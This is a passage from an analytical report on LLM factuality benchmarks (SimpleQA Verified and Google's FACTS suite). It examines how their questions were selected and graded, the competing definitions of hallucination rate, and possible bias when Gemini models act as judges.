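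Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. Models also did better after a run of correct facts and worse after a run of errors. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as earlier errors leading to later ones, but it could also reflect the mix of topics, since models are more likely to get several facts right in a row on a well-known topic. Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that errors led to more errors when they planted some in biographies. All sixteen models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, so the link may be stronger or weaker in a model like Gemini 3 Pro.

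### SimpleQA and its faults

SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). OpenAI's question writers had to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. They could keep a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models was wrong. A second person then answered each question independently, and OpenAI dropped the question if the two people's answers disagreed.

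As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues traced 28 of the disagreements to faults in the questions or reference answers, and so estimated the test's error rate at about 3%. In one case, reputable sources give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Another question had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

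Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found more extensive problems. SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, eight about vehicle registration codes in India, and seven about which episode of *South Park* an event occurs in. Haas and colleagues suspect that poorly designed incentives led the question writers to submit many similar questions. A developer could gain up to 2.7 percentage points by training a model on one list of Colombian towns. The test also leans toward science and technology, and a third of its answers are dates, so a model that is bad at dates scores worse than its general knowledge would suggest.

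### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues cut the set down in stages and tracked the effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1, which here combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions the model attempted:

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
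| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI use | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, other answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that three models all got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

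To find questions with similar meanings, the researchers used software that turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar questions. They then looked for shared words and reviewed the close matches by hand. They also removed 809 questions, almost a quarter of all those cut, regardless of quality, because the websites behind them had restricted how AI companies may use their pages.

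When Haas and colleagues had to choose among questions, they favored those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This keeps the test difficult, but it also favors questions with wrong reference answers, because correct responses to those questions are marked wrong. That may be why the check for conflicting sources then removed 145 of 1,218 questions (12%), although Wei and colleagues had estimated an error rate of 3%. Haas and colleagues may also have applied a stricter standard.

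Choosing questions this way puts the three models used as filters at a disadvantage, and perhaps their close relatives too. F1 scores were lower on the new test than on the old one by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 4.0 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.4 for Claude Sonnet 4, while those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 changed little. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor to the Gemini model used as a filter, dropped only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

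### A new grader and the first results

SimpleQA's grader is a language model that labels each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. To find the grader's weak points, Haas and colleagues had it grade every response ten times with high randomness, and then they read the responses whose grades varied most.

One problem was that the old instructions required numbers to match to the last significant figure, so the grader rejected an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 because the reference answer was 2,111,578. The new reference answers include an acceptable range. Counts of up to 50 and inherently exact figures must still match exactly, but medium-sized quantities can be off by about 1% and those above 10,000 by about 5%. This change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 by 1.9 points.

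The new instructions also require the grader to ignore extra information and judge only the direct answer. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted, so a model can't gain by listing guesses. A response that expresses doubt but settles on an answer is marked correct or incorrect, so "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1986" gets the same grade as "1986". The test gives credit for declining to answer, but not for the faithful uncertainty that Yona and colleagues propose.

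Both of Google's closed-book tests report the same four figures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Hedging rate** is the share that it declines to answer.
- **Attempted accuracy** is the share of correct answers among the questions it attempts.
- **F1** combines accuracy and attempted accuracy with the usual formula, which here simplifies to 2 × accuracy / (2 − hedging rate), with both rates as fractions.

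These are some of the launch results for SimpleQA Verified, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the grader. The column of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting accuracy and hedging from 100%:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hedging rate | Attempted accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.9% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 53.8% | 52.3 |
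| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 52.0% | 51.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 54.1% | 28.3 |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.8% | 23.4 |

With 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about three points, so GPT-5 and o3 are effectively tied, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over them is about as large as chance could produce. Claude Opus 4 answered only about a third of the questions. When it did answer, it was right about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. It gave far fewer wrong answers than either, but its F1 is about half of theirs.

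Models that can use tools such as web search get nearly every question right, according to Haas and colleagues, so the scores are meaningful only when the model works from memory. Even then, a model may have already seen the questions, because they are public. On its *SimpleQA Verified* page, the research group Epoch AI reports its own runs of the test and lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct as probably contaminated in this way.

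### How FACTS Parametric selects its questions

FACTS Parametric, released in December 2025, keeps half of its questions private. SimpleQA's writers had looked for facts that would trip up a model, but Cheng and colleagues started from what people want to know:

1. They collected questions that reflected the interests of many users, then picked the least common topics among them, since the popular ones were too easy.
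2. Language models filtered these for questions about a single stable fact with a short, unambiguous answer.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question with the help of web search. A question stayed in only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the answer.
4. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered without search. A question stayed in only if none of them matched Gemini's answer.
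5. Three people independently checked each question and answer against the web and looked for a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact. They could correct a faulty question or answer, in which case another person made the final decision.

This left 2,104 questions. Some read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" (Corpus Christi, Texas). Others are more specialized, such as one about the boiling point of triphosgene (206 °C, with answers from 203 to 206 accepted).

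The team required a Wikipedia page because developers almost certainly train their models on Wikipedia. A wrong answer is then more likely to be a failure of recall, of the kind that Calderon and colleagues found, than a result of the model never having seen the fact. SimpleQA also draws on Wikipedia, which was a source for about 3,500 of its questions.

Using open-weight models as the filter avoids selecting against any of the commercial models in the published results. However, the five models would also fail to match Gemini's answer whenever that answer was wrong, so the filter concentrates mistakes among the remaining questions, which makes the human checks essential. Those checks can't restore questions for which Gemini found no supported answer, which may bias the set slightly toward questions whose answers Gemini can find.

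Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge. It grades each response three times, and the benchmark averages the grades. Cheng and colleagues added a fourth label, "unknown", for when the judge can't determine whether the response matches the reference answer.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 have similar accuracy on FACTS Parametric but behave differently when they are unsure. These are their results per 1,000 questions:

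| | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 570 | 557 |
| Wrong answers | 411 | 310 |
| Declined | 19 | 133 |
| Accuracy | 57.0% | 55.7% |
| Attempted accuracy | 58.2% | 64.3% |
| F1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

o3 scores higher than GPT-5 on accuracy because it gave 13 more correct answers, and its 101 extra wrong answers don't lower its score. GPT-5 could overtake o3 by guessing on the 133 questions it declined. It would need to get only 14 right, even though the other 119 guesses would add wrong answers.

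F1 puts GPT-5 ahead, but it still rewards some guessing. *Thomson* (2026), a report from another model developer that uses SimpleQA Verified, describes abstention under F1 as "neither free nor fatal". As with F1@K, answering one more question raises the expected score if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. GPT-5 would therefore gain, on average, from giving any answer with a better than 30% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues described a version of this loophole, which they credit to Adam Kalai.

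A fixed penalty for wrong answers would remove the incentive to guess when unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the prompt, to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Answering then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *t*. At a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1 point, which would give o3 about 16 points per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 25. At 90% the penalty is 9 points, and both models would score far below zero, the score for declining every question. But neither model was told of any such penalty when it took the test. Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the prompt so that a model can take the penalty into account when deciding whether to answer.

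To adjust, a model must judge how likely it is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. Asking the same question 100 times gave a better signal, because the more often a model repeated an answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly equaled its accuracy. This supports the suggestion by Yona and colleagues that models should base their expressions of doubt on how consistently they answer.

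How often a model declines also depends heavily on the instructions. In August 2026, Epoch AI began adding a short note to each SimpleQA Verified question, describing the task as a guessing game with no penalty for wrong answers. The average hedging rate among the models it retested fell from 15% to under 1%. Without the note, Claude 4.5 Haiku had declined 82% of the questions and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 64%, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy measured without such an instruction therefore understates the stored knowledge of cautious models. Epoch AI's version compares stored knowledge more fairly, but it no longer tests whether a model can identify the questions it would get wrong.

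### Three definitions of a hallucination rate

Accuracy and the hedging rate are enough to calculate the share of wrong answers, but researchers disagree about what to divide the wrong answers by. This table applies three definitions to the published FACTS Parametric results:

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 76.4% | 55.7% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
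| Declined | 1.4% | 13.3% | 31.3% | 67.6% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 22% | 31% | 40% | 16% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempts | 22% | 36% | 58% | 50% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 94% | 70% | 56% | 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks better than GPT-5, and GPT-5 better than Claude 4.5 Sonnet, if the rate is a share of all questions or of attempts. The order of these three reverses if the rate is a share of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. GPT-5 mini has the lowest rate of the four under two definitions, but half of the answers it does give are wrong.

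Measuring hallucinations as a share of all questions shows users how many false answers to expect per hundred similar questions. Kalai and colleagues use this definition to compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, at 24% to 22%, but it answered 75% of the questions wrongly, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of models' knowledge, uses the same definition. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B both answered 38.8% of its questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 30% and 59% because Llama declined to answer far more often. The drawback of this measure is that the rate falls both when a model learns more facts and when it declines more questions, so a model that refused to answer anything would score a perfect 0%.

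The share of attempted questions that a model answers incorrectly is useful to someone who already has an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong. This error rate equals 100% minus attempted accuracy. Declining questions lowers it only if the model declines those it is more likely to get wrong. But the rate doesn't reflect how many questions the model leaves unanswered, so a model that attempts only the ten easiest can score very well.

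Dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions not answered correctly shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Jackson and colleagues, at the testing company Artificial Analysis, use this definition, as does *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with little knowledge but a low rate can work well with a search tool, because it can identify when a search is needed. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro is poor at admitting ignorance, since it gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

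Under this definition, a model's hallucination rate can also rise when it learns more. Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 40/70, or 57%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still gives 40 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 40/50, or 80%. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a rate of 100%. The rate is useful for comparing models that know about the same amount, but it can mislead when one model knows much more than another.

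Google sometimes also reports an error rate. When it announced the FACTS suite, Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 3 Pro had cut the "error rate" on FACTS Search, the suite's web search test, by 55% compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 55% figure matches the published scores only if the error rate is 100% minus accuracy, which counts declined questions as errors. If only wrong answers count, the reduction is about 50%.

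## Answering with search and from images: the rest of the FACTS suite

SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric measure what a model can recall. Of the two remaining tests in the FACTS suite, FACTS Search gives the model a web search tool and FACTS Multimodal gives it an image. A model may answer wrongly on these tests because it searches badly, misreads what it finds or sees, or misremembers a fact.

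### Questions that take several searches

A question is certain to need a search only if its answer is on the web but not in the model's training data. This is hard to arrange for many models at once, because developers train them on different texts up to different dates. Cheng and colleagues instead asked about obscure subjects and combined several facts in one question. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, of which 890 are public, in four groups:

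| Group | Questions | Origin | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Tail | 328 | Human writers | How many solo studio albums had the owner of 2017's most followed Instagram account released by then? (Two) |
| Wiki Two-Hop | 932 | Wikipedia facts, with the subject's name replaced by a description | In which month of 2017 did the European Medicines Agency grant orphan status to the drug numbered DB11978 in a drug database? (October) |
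| Wiki Multi-Doc | 268 | Gemini, using several Wikipedia pages | What is the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, each identified by a clue? (5,821) |
| KG Hops | 356 | Chains of facts in Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things | Which of the films written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first? (*Grave of the Vampire*) |

A hop is a step from one fact to the next. The question about *The Sopranos* takes three steps:

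1. Find out who created the series. It was David Chase.
2. Find the films Chase wrote. They include *Grave of the Vampire*, *Not Fade Away* and *The Many Saints of Newark*.
3. Compare the release dates, which are 1972, 2012 and 2021. The earliest film is *Grave of the Vampire*.

A mistake at any step usually makes the answer wrong. For example, if the model finds a list that omits Chase's early horror film, it will answer *Not Fade Away*. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three steps right only 73% of the time.

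The two-hop questions make up half of the test. The researchers produced them by taking a simple question, such as where John Lennon was born, and replacing the name with a description, such as "Yoko Ono's spouse". This can make a clear question ambiguous. Ono, for example, married three times.

### Checking and filtering the questions

Three people checked every question and answer with Google Search. The team kept a question only if all three agreed that its answer was correct, unique, and unlikely to change in the next five years.

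Other filters removed easy questions. The Hard Tail question writers had to confirm that the first page of search results didn't give the answer and that Gemini 1.5 failed even with search. For the Multi-Doc group, the team dropped any question that Gemini could answer with search. The team also removed questions from all four groups if Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them correctly from memory.

As with SimpleQA Verified, the last filter puts the model it uses at a disadvantage. This may be one reason Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest accuracy of the 15 models tested, at 60.0%.

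The filter also doesn't show that stronger models need to search. Cheng and colleagues published no scores for the 15 models with search turned off, so it isn't clear how much of each score comes from searching and how much from memory. In an early trial they reported of the two-hop questions, the Gemini models of the time scored 30% without search and 38% with it, so search evidently didn't help those models much.

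### Results with the same search engine

Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, and receives the same description of it. When a model sends a query, the software adds the results to the text the model is reading. The model can then search again or answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the answers with the same three labels as SimpleQA.

These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Hedging rate | Attempted accuracy | Searches per question |
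|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 11.8% | 4.4% | 87.6% | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 85.5% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 75.3% | 19.3% | 5.4% | 79.6% | 4.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2% | 9.9% | 16.9% | 88.2% | 4.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 69.8% | 8.0% | 22.2% | 89.7% | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.9% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 87.5% | 4.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly and searched less than most other models. It may write better queries, but it also has more facts stored in its parameters. A model that has already learned who created *The Sopranos* can skip the first search. GPT-4.1 searched least of all (3.2 times per question) but scored only 64.6%, so searching less isn't in itself a sign of skill.

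The Claude models declined more questions and were slightly more accurate on those they answered. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's lead over Gemini 3 Pro in attempted accuracy is only 2.1 points, which could be due to chance. Per 1,000 questions, Sonnet gave 38 fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro but also 140 fewer correct ones. Sonnet is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does almost four times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

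GPT-5 mini scored low on FACTS Parametric, but with search it was as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro on the questions it attempted. This fits Jackson and colleagues' argument that search can make up for a model's limited knowledge if the model searches when it needs to.

Using one search engine makes the comparison fairer, but people normally use these models with other search tools. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, a news report on the launch, mentions that its writers found GPT-5.1 with the "Thinking" setting best for complex searches, though this was an impression rather than a test result. GPT-5.1 scored 62.4% on FACTS Search, the second-lowest result, but OpenAI's own search tool and a setting that allows more reasoning could both make the product better than that score suggests.

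### Facts that change

FACTS Search only includes questions whose answers should stay the same for five years. This excludes the recent information people often search for, such as a current price or the latest election result. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the suite doesn't cover fast-changing information.

Google researchers had already built a test for it. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions in four equal groups. Answers in the first group almost never change, those in the second change over several years, and those in the third change within a year, such as the title of Brad Pitt's most recent film. Questions in the fourth group are based on a mistake, which a model has to point out to get credit. One asks in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open, where he wasn't allowed to play.

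The researchers also developed FreshPrompt, a simple way to give a model search results. It sends the question to Google unchanged and collects text from the results, along with their dates. It then sorts them from oldest to newest and puts up to ten in the prompt, after five worked examples. The model answers without any further training. These are GPT-4's scores on 500 of the questions in April 2023, under a strict rule that fails an answer for any false or outdated statement:

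| Type of question | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with FreshPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answer almost never changes | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Answer changes over several years | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Answer changes within a year | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| Question based on a mistake | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All questions | 28.6% | 75.6% |

Even with search results, GPT-4 got about two in five of the fast-changing questions wrong. Newer models would probably do much better, but this error rate suggests that FACTS Search leaves out a particularly hard kind of question. The amount of evidence mattered more than its order. Giving GPT-4 one result instead of ten lowered its overall score to 61.4%, while shuffling the results lowered it by about two points.

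Vu and colleagues tested adding an instruction to check whether the question had a valid premise. With FreshPrompt, this raised GPT-3.5's score on questions with false premises from 36.3% to 59.7%, but lowered its overall score from 56.0% to 35.2% because the model did much worse on valid questions. GPT-4's overall score barely changed.

A test like FreshQA needs constant maintenance. The researchers gave each question a date for its next review and left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. Between updates, the grader can still mark a correct new answer wrong. FACTS Search avoids this problem by using questions with stable answers, which also allows a fair comparison of models tested months apart.

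### Sources and citations

FACTS Search grades only the final answer, so a model can read an irrelevant page, answer correctly from memory and get full credit. The test doesn't require citations, so it can't show whether the pages a model cites in a long answer support its claims. It also doesn't measure whether a model can tell a reliable page from an unreliable one. Brave may return some poor pages, but the three human checkers removed questions whose answers they found doubtful. The remaining questions tend to have answers that a careful reader can confirm, which isn't true of everything people search for.

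Responses with a correct main answer can often contain false statements too. Vu and colleagues graded each response by both the strict rule and a relaxed rule that looked mostly at the main answer. Perplexity scored 14 points lower under the strict rule, so about one in seven of its responses had an acceptable main answer but broke the strict rule, often because of a false or outdated detail. A judge that compares only the main answer with a reference would miss such details.

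### Two verdicts on an answer about an image

FACTS Multimodal has 1,522 questions about images, 711 of them public. The questions require models to describe a scene, read a chart, identify an object or reason about what an image shows. Many require knowledge as well as vision. For example, a model shown a brown butterfly can't tell from the photograph alone that the genus is *Racta*.

For each question, human annotators wrote a rubric, a list of facts about the image and its subject. They marked a fact as essential if a complete answer needs it, and as non-essential if it only adds context. A judge model then gives two verdicts:

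- **Coverage:** does the response include the essential facts?
- **No contradiction:** is the response free of claims that conflict with any fact in the rubric, with common knowledge or with the image?

A response counts as accurate only if it passes both.

One question includes a photo of an orange locomotive in a museum and asks what it is and what year it was introduced. The rubric lists two essential facts, that the locomotive is number 2203 of the Sonora–Baja California railway and that it was introduced in 1949. The non-essential facts include the name of the museum. The sample response identifies the locomotive correctly but dates the model line to 1939 and this unit to 1945. The judge found that the response covered one essential fact and contradicted the other.

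The rubric appears to be wrong. The manufacturer built number 2203 in January 1945 for an American railway, and the first locomotive of that model dates from 1939. The Mexican railway's numbers 2201 and 2202, which belong to a later model, date from 1949, so the annotator may have confused them with 2203. Cheng and colleagues present this response as an example of an error that the judge caught, but the response's dates seem right. The paper describes no second check of the rubrics like the three-person check in FACTS Search, so it's hard to know how common such mistakes are.

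An error about a non-essential fact can also fail a response. Another prompt asks for a detailed description of a mural by the artist Kay Rosen. The response covers all four essential facts but places the artist's name in white letters on the mural, when it is in black letters below. That error fails the whole response, although leaving the name out would not have been penalized.

However, a response can pass with an unsupported detail. If it invented a route that the locomotive used to run, the judge would report a contradiction only if the rubric, the image or common knowledge ruled that route out. FACTS Grounding would fail a response that invented a similar detail about a document.

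### Complete answers and contradictions

Gemini models did better on coverage, and GPT models on avoiding contradictions. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its responses and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. For GPT-5, the figures were 59.9% and 64.7%. Because an accurate response has to pass both verdicts, these rates also show how each model failed:

| Outcome | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 |
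|---|---|---|---|
| Passed both | 46.1% | 44.1% | 25.7% |
| Covered the facts, but with a contradiction | 22.3% | 15.8% | 32.1% |
| No contradiction, but facts missing | 11.2% | 20.6% | 6.3% |
| Failed both | 20.4% | 19.5% | 35.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have nearly the same accuracy, with a gap well within the margin of error of about 3.5 points. But Gemini's complete answers more often contain something false, while GPT-5 more often leaves out something the user needs. Longer responses from Gemini would produce this difference, but the paper doesn't report response lengths.

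### How well the image judge matches people

Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human raters on each verdict. For coverage, both estimated what share of the essential facts each response included. The rank correlation between their estimates was 0.64, where 1 means both put the responses in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The researchers then converted the shares to yes-or-no verdicts, with a cutoff at half the essential facts. For contradictions, human raters read each response sentence by sentence.

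| | Coverage | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 72.3 | 78.2 |
| Good responses that the judge passed | 64.2% | 82.3% |
| Bad responses that the judge caught | 82.6% | 78.3% |

Both macro-F1 scores are higher than the FACTS Grounding judges' scores of about 65. The image judge missed about 22% of the responses with contradictions, while the Grounding judges passed between a third and a half of ungrounded responses. These figures come from different tasks and sets of responses, so the image judge isn't necessarily better.

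The judge was much too strict on coverage, rejecting more than a third of the responses that people had passed. If its errors on the two verdicts were independent, a flawless response would pass both only about 53% of the time (64.2% × 82.3%). The best model in the launch results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 46.9%. According to Doroshenko, it still ranked first among 21 models in March 2026, and its score had not changed.

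But 53% can't be the exact ceiling. At these error rates, no model could score above 64.2% on coverage, yet three Gemini models did. A response that contains every essential fact is probably easier to recognize than one that contains just over half, so the judge may pass more of the best responses than the table suggests. Still, some of the failures are probably the judge's errors. Google DeepMind cites the low scores across the suite as evidence that models have considerable room to improve, but part of the gap between 47% and 100% may be impossible for any model to close.

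### What the FACTS Score averages

The FACTS Score is the average of a model's accuracy on Grounding, Multimodal, Parametric and Search. Each test counts for a quarter, whatever its number of questions. Gemini 3 Pro's score is

(69.0 + 46.1 + 76.4 + 83.8) / 4 = 68.8

Models with similar averages can have very different strengths:

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS Score |
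|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |

OpenAI's o3 ranks just above Claude 4.5 Opus overall, but Claude's 26-point lead on Grounding matters more when choosing a model to summarize contracts. Different weights could also change the ranking. If Search counted for half of the score and the other tests for a sixth each, GPT-5 would move ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 67.1 to 62.7.

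The average weights the tests equally, but scores on Parametric range from 15.8% to 76.4%, while those on Search range only from 60.0% to 83.8%. Differences in memory therefore affect the overall ranking much more than differences in search do, even though many users let the model search. The average also treats a declined question as a wrong answer, which lowers the Claude models' scores on both Parametric and Search.

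The same score also means different things on different tests. A score of 70% on Grounding is near the highest its judges are likely to give, while 70% on Search is middling. An average of the two therefore reflects differences between judges as well as differences between models.

A single number can also make it hard to see why a model did better or worse. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (2026), a model card (a summary of a model's test results and limitations), compares this low-cost model with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. The newer model scored higher on SimpleQA Verified (43.3% against 28.1%) but had a lower FACTS Score (40.6% against 50.4%). Because the FACTS Score is an average of four tests, the 9.8-point drop means a total loss of about 39 points. If Flash-Lite did better on Parametric, its combined loss on the other three tests must be even larger. The card doesn't give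 the four scores, so a developer can't tell whether the weakness is in documents, images or search.

Doroshenko reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro topped Kaggle's overall leaderboard in March 2026 with an average of 67.71%, scoring 78.93% on Parametric and 85.56% on Search. Both scores are higher than Gemini 3 Pro's at launch, but the overall average is lower. Its scores on the other two tests must therefore average about 53%, compared with 58% for Gemini 3 Pro. Either the newer model did worse with documents and images, or Kaggle's later runs aren't fully comparable with the launch results.

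Two later model cards, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), list no FACTS Score in their results.

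## How far Google's own tests can be trusted

Google wrote the four FACTS tests, and its subsidiary Kaggle hosts them and runs every model through them. When the full suite launched in December 2025, a Gemini model came first on all four. Gemini models also helped to build or grade most of the tests, as Cheng and colleagues describe:

| Test | Gemini's part in making the questions | Judge | Public prompts | Private prompts |
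|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | None described | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | 860 | 859 |
| Multimodal | None described | Not named | 711 | 811 |
| Parametric | Gave the provisional answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,052 | 1,052 |
| Search | Wrote one group of questions and filtered out easy ones | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 890 | 994 |

The FACTS Score weights its four tests equally. Gemini models grade all of Parametric and Search and half of Grounding, so their grades determine at least five-eighths of the score.

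### Judges that grade their own answers

The three models used as judges in the first version of FACTS Grounding were also among the models tested. Jacovi and colleagues found that judges generally rated their own responses higher than those of other models, by an average of 3.23% (presumably percentage points). One possible cause is shared errors. If a judge and the model it grades have both learned the same false fact, the judge may not flag a response that adds that fact to what the document says.

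The 3.23% is an average, and the published scores suggest that the three judges behaved differently. Raw scores are misleading here because some judges are more lenient than others. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 90.0% of its own responses, while the other two judges passed an average of 79.1% of them, but it was generous to every model. GPT-4o passed only 73.8% of its own responses, and the other judges passed 82.8%. Subtracting each judge's average for all nine models removes most of this effect:

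| Model | Points above average, judged by itself | Points above average, judged by the other two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.2 | 6.3 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.7 | 2.2 | +3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5 | 4.9 | +2.6 |

By this rough measure, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own responses and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not. But a lenient judge scores the better models close together near the top of the scale, so Gemini 1.5 Pro could have had a small preference for its own responses that this measure missed.

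Google's models still lead that first test when the Gemini judge's verdicts are left out, with Gemini 2.0 Flash first at 81.4% and Gemini 1.5 Flash second at 80.5%. The only change near the top is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, 76.8% to 76.6%. The two rival judges each scored the public and private prompts separately, and a Gemini model led three of the four resulting rankings. In the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the judge and also ranked first.

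Version 2 has two judges, neither from Anthropic. If each judge favored its own company's models by 3.23 points, the Grounding scores of Google's and OpenAI's models would rise by about 1.6 points, while those of Anthropic's and xAI's models would not change. That effect is small compared with the 12-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus.

The effect on the overall FACTS Score could be larger, because Gemini grades more of it. If Gemini judges favored all Gemini models by 3.23 points on every test they are known to grade, a Gemini model would gain about 2 points overall. The same preference in GPT-5, which grades half of Grounding, would give OpenAI's models 0.4 points. Without these gains, Gemini 3 Pro would still be first, since it leads GPT-5 by 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 by only 0.3 points, so it could lose second place. The true size of the preference may be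 quite different, because the 3.23-point figure comes from older models grading long responses.

### Gemini as the only grader

A judge model has less room for favoritism when answers are short, because it only has to decide whether a name or number matches the reference. FACTS Parametric uses Gemini 2.5 Pro as its sole judge. Cheng and colleagues compared it with a panel in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 each graded once, and the ranking of the tested models stayed the same. They kept the single judge because it made the benchmark simpler to maintain.

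The check is reassuring, but a stable ranking doesn't rule out a moderate bias. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost 18 points higher than Grok 4, the best model from another company, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored over 4 points higher. A 4-point bias would therefore leave the top of the ranking unchanged. Lower down, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4.5 Opus were only 0.1 points apart, so even a slight bias could have changed their order. The panel's scores would show how much each model gained or lost, but the paper reports only that the ranking held. Gemini also supplied a third of the panel's grades.

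Another concern is that the reference answers may favor Gemini. The human checkers for Parametric saw Gemini's provisional answer and a supporting web page before making their judgment, and people who start from a plausible answer may be more likely to accept it. OpenAI's procedure for the original SimpleQA was stricter, since a second person answered each question without seeing the first answer. If the Parametric checkers accepted wrong answers from Gemini on 2% of the questions, a Gemini model that repeated all those answers would gain 2 points, and a rival that answered those questions correctly would lose 2. Errors on that scale could change the order of closely matched models, but they could not account for Gemini 3 Pro's lead.

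Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only grader for FACTS Search, and it is older and smaller than most of the models it grades. Cheng and colleagues don't describe comparing it with a mixed panel of graders. However, they filtered out questions that earlier Gemini models could answer, which puts Gemini at a disadvantage.

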